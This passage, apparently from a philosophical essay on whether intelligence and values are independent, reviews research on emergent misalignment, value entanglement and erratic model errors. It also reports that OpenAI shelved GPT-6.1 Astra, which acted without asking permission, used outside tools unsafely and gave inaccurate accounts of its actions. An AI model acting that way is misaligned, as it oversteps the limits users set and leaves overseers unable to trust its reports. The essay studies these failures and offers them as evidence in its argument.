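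A bad disposition can even spread through examples with no obvious moral content. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. This would be hard to explain if the insecure code had taught GPT-4.1 only separate bad coding habits.

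Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil character. They measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representation. The further away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models merely instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern.

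In one experiment, a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the internal direction associated with its own misbehaviour reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code increased it to 15.28%. If both models had acquired the same evil character, removing the second direction should also have reduced the rate.

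The reported correlation probably overstates how well one can predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged up to 20 questions at a time and reported the result from whichever layer of each model fit best. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), that the damage is uneven and partly predictable from the model before fine-tuning.

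It is also hard to tell how deep the change goes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but differences in the length of the training answers explained most of the recovery. Other cures may only hide the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues in which treated models passed general tests but still misbehaved on questions that resembled their original training.

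The results of Domingues and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model's bad behaviour reflects a general tendency to a large extent, but not entirely. A model's score on Betley's eight questions accounts for about 60% of the variation in its profile of bad behaviour. But among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of bad behaviour. Fine-tuning made Gemma-4-31B more deceptive and hardly worse in any other way, although deception was already common in these models beforehand.

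Such a model resembles the mixed characters that Kant refused to recognise. Emergent misalignment sometimes indicates that vices occur together, but that gives little support to claim C, that no agent's inclination can be morally neutral. Even if vices were closely connected in every model that has them, a model with neither vices nor virtues could still exist.

### Confusing one kind of good with another

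Bad behaviour may spread partly because models conflate different kinds of goodness. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested for this conflation in *Value Entanglement*, using 17 descriptions of actions, each written with four different levels of grammatical error. People's ratings of the sentences' morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but in some models the two were clearly correlated (0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B).

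Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 out of 10 to a grammatically correct sentence about a parent who abandons children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to an equally correct sentence about spending one's retirement savings on clean water for villages. Moral content affected the model's grammar scores, but bad grammar had little effect on its moral ratings.

Moral value also affected ratings of economic value. The researchers added an object of known price to each sentence, such as a $25 watch on a nurse's wrist during a kidney donation. Qwen2.5 7B's economic ratings correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings but only 0.24 with the actual prices. This result is harder to interpret, because a model might reasonably treat the kidney as the most valuable thing in the sentence. The researchers compared the ratings with shop prices rather than with the judgements of people who had read the same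 sentences.

Cho and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from the many uses of words like "good" in ordinary writing. They found it in raw models as well as in models with further training, so rewards from developers are not needed to produce it. They also suggest that it explains emergent misalignment. If a model already represents insecure code and cruelty similarly, training it towards one may move it towards the other. They have not yet tested this.

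In value entanglement, a model's moral reactions distort its judgement of plain facts. Better models can avoid this mistake. Large closed models did not show it in their answers, and suppressing the moral direction inside Qwen2.5 7B made its economic ratings more accurate, raising their correlation with real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. This weakens the case for treating value entanglement as evidence against the independence of intelligence and values, although the distortion fits the theory that knowledge and values develop together.

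In this case, separating facts from moral approval made a model more competent, as a supporter of A would expect. A model's parameter count had almost no relation to how entangled its ratings were, so size alone doesn't produce the separation. Smaller closed models still showed some of the confusion. GPT-5.4 Nano, for example, rated grammar almost as people did, but moral value affected its economic ratings.

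### A more capable model that behaved worse

In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October as planned (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had improved at complex tasks and was less likely to stop before finishing a job, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But it had become worse at staying within the limits that users set. It could continue without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

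OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was also more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The original report did not identify the evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

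This case counts against a version of D on which every gain in intelligence improves an agent's goals. It is less of a problem for the view that intelligence leads to goodness only in the end, since an agent could get worse before it gets better, as a child may on the way to becoming a decent adult. It is consistent with A, which allows a more capable agent to have better goals, worse goals or the same ones.

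The behaviour may come from the same persistence that improved the model's performance, rather than from a new goal. A model that pushes through obstacles will finish more jobs, but it will also push through some obstacles that are there for a reason, such as the need to ask permission. Jain described a trade-off of this kind. Inaccurate reports could likewise come from carelessness rather than a wish to deceive. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause.

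Decisions like this one also affect what outsiders can learn from released models. Suppose a company trains 100 models and 20 of them behave badly. If its tests catch 15 of those and it withholds them, the public sees 85 models, of which 5, or about 6%, behave badly. If companies test their most capable models most strictly, the link between capability and good conduct will look stronger among released models than training alone would make it. The surveys of shared values could have this bias because they cover models that developers chose to release.

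### Whether the failures of capable models look like goals

The sand counter would do harm consistently, because every harmful act would serve the count. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of real models look like this or more like accidents. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

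Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. A student who adds up a bill several times has high bias if they make the same mistake each time, and high variance if they get a different wrong total each time. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" for the share of the error that comes from variance.

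A better model can have higher incoherence, which is the share of its error that comes from variance (erratic mistakes) rather than bias. Suppose a weak model has a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.04. Its error is 0.20 and its incoherence is 0.04/0.20 = 20%. A stronger model with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.03 has an error of only 0.05, but its incoherence is 0.03/0.05 = 60%.

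The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more erratic on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about disconnection. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or more erratic on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

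Hägele and colleagues also found that giving a model a larger budget for reasoning usually made its errors slightly less erratic, which fits the finding that reasoning makes preferences more coherent. The erratic errors came when a model happened to reason for an unusually long time, often because the question was hard. Both studies are therefore compatible with the view that reasoning helps a model to be consistent, and that consistency is harder on difficult questions.

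In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias (consistent error) fell faster with model size than variance (inconsistent error), so larger models improved more at identifying the goal than at pursuing it steadily.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a bad goal consistently. This is a reason to doubt that current models have a single final goal like the sand counter's. It doesn't refute the stronger version of B, since an erratic agent can still care more about some outcomes than others. It also doesn't bear directly on A, because a consistent agent could exist even if today's training rarely produces one.

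The argument is weakest where it infers a model's goals from its answers to exam questions. A model that gives varied wrong answers about chemistry may just lack the relevant knowledge, which tells us little about its goals. The sand counter might also make erratic mistakes about chemistry while its goal of counting sand stayed the same.

Erratic errors may also become rarer. In one test, averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. Averaging doesn't work for irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, because the model can't repeat them. Other ways of correcting errors might work better.

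The tasks in these experiments also had clear and correct targets. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the results could be very different if developers rewarded the wrong thing. Greater capability might then remove the random errors and the failures to learn the target, leaving only the mistake in the target itself.
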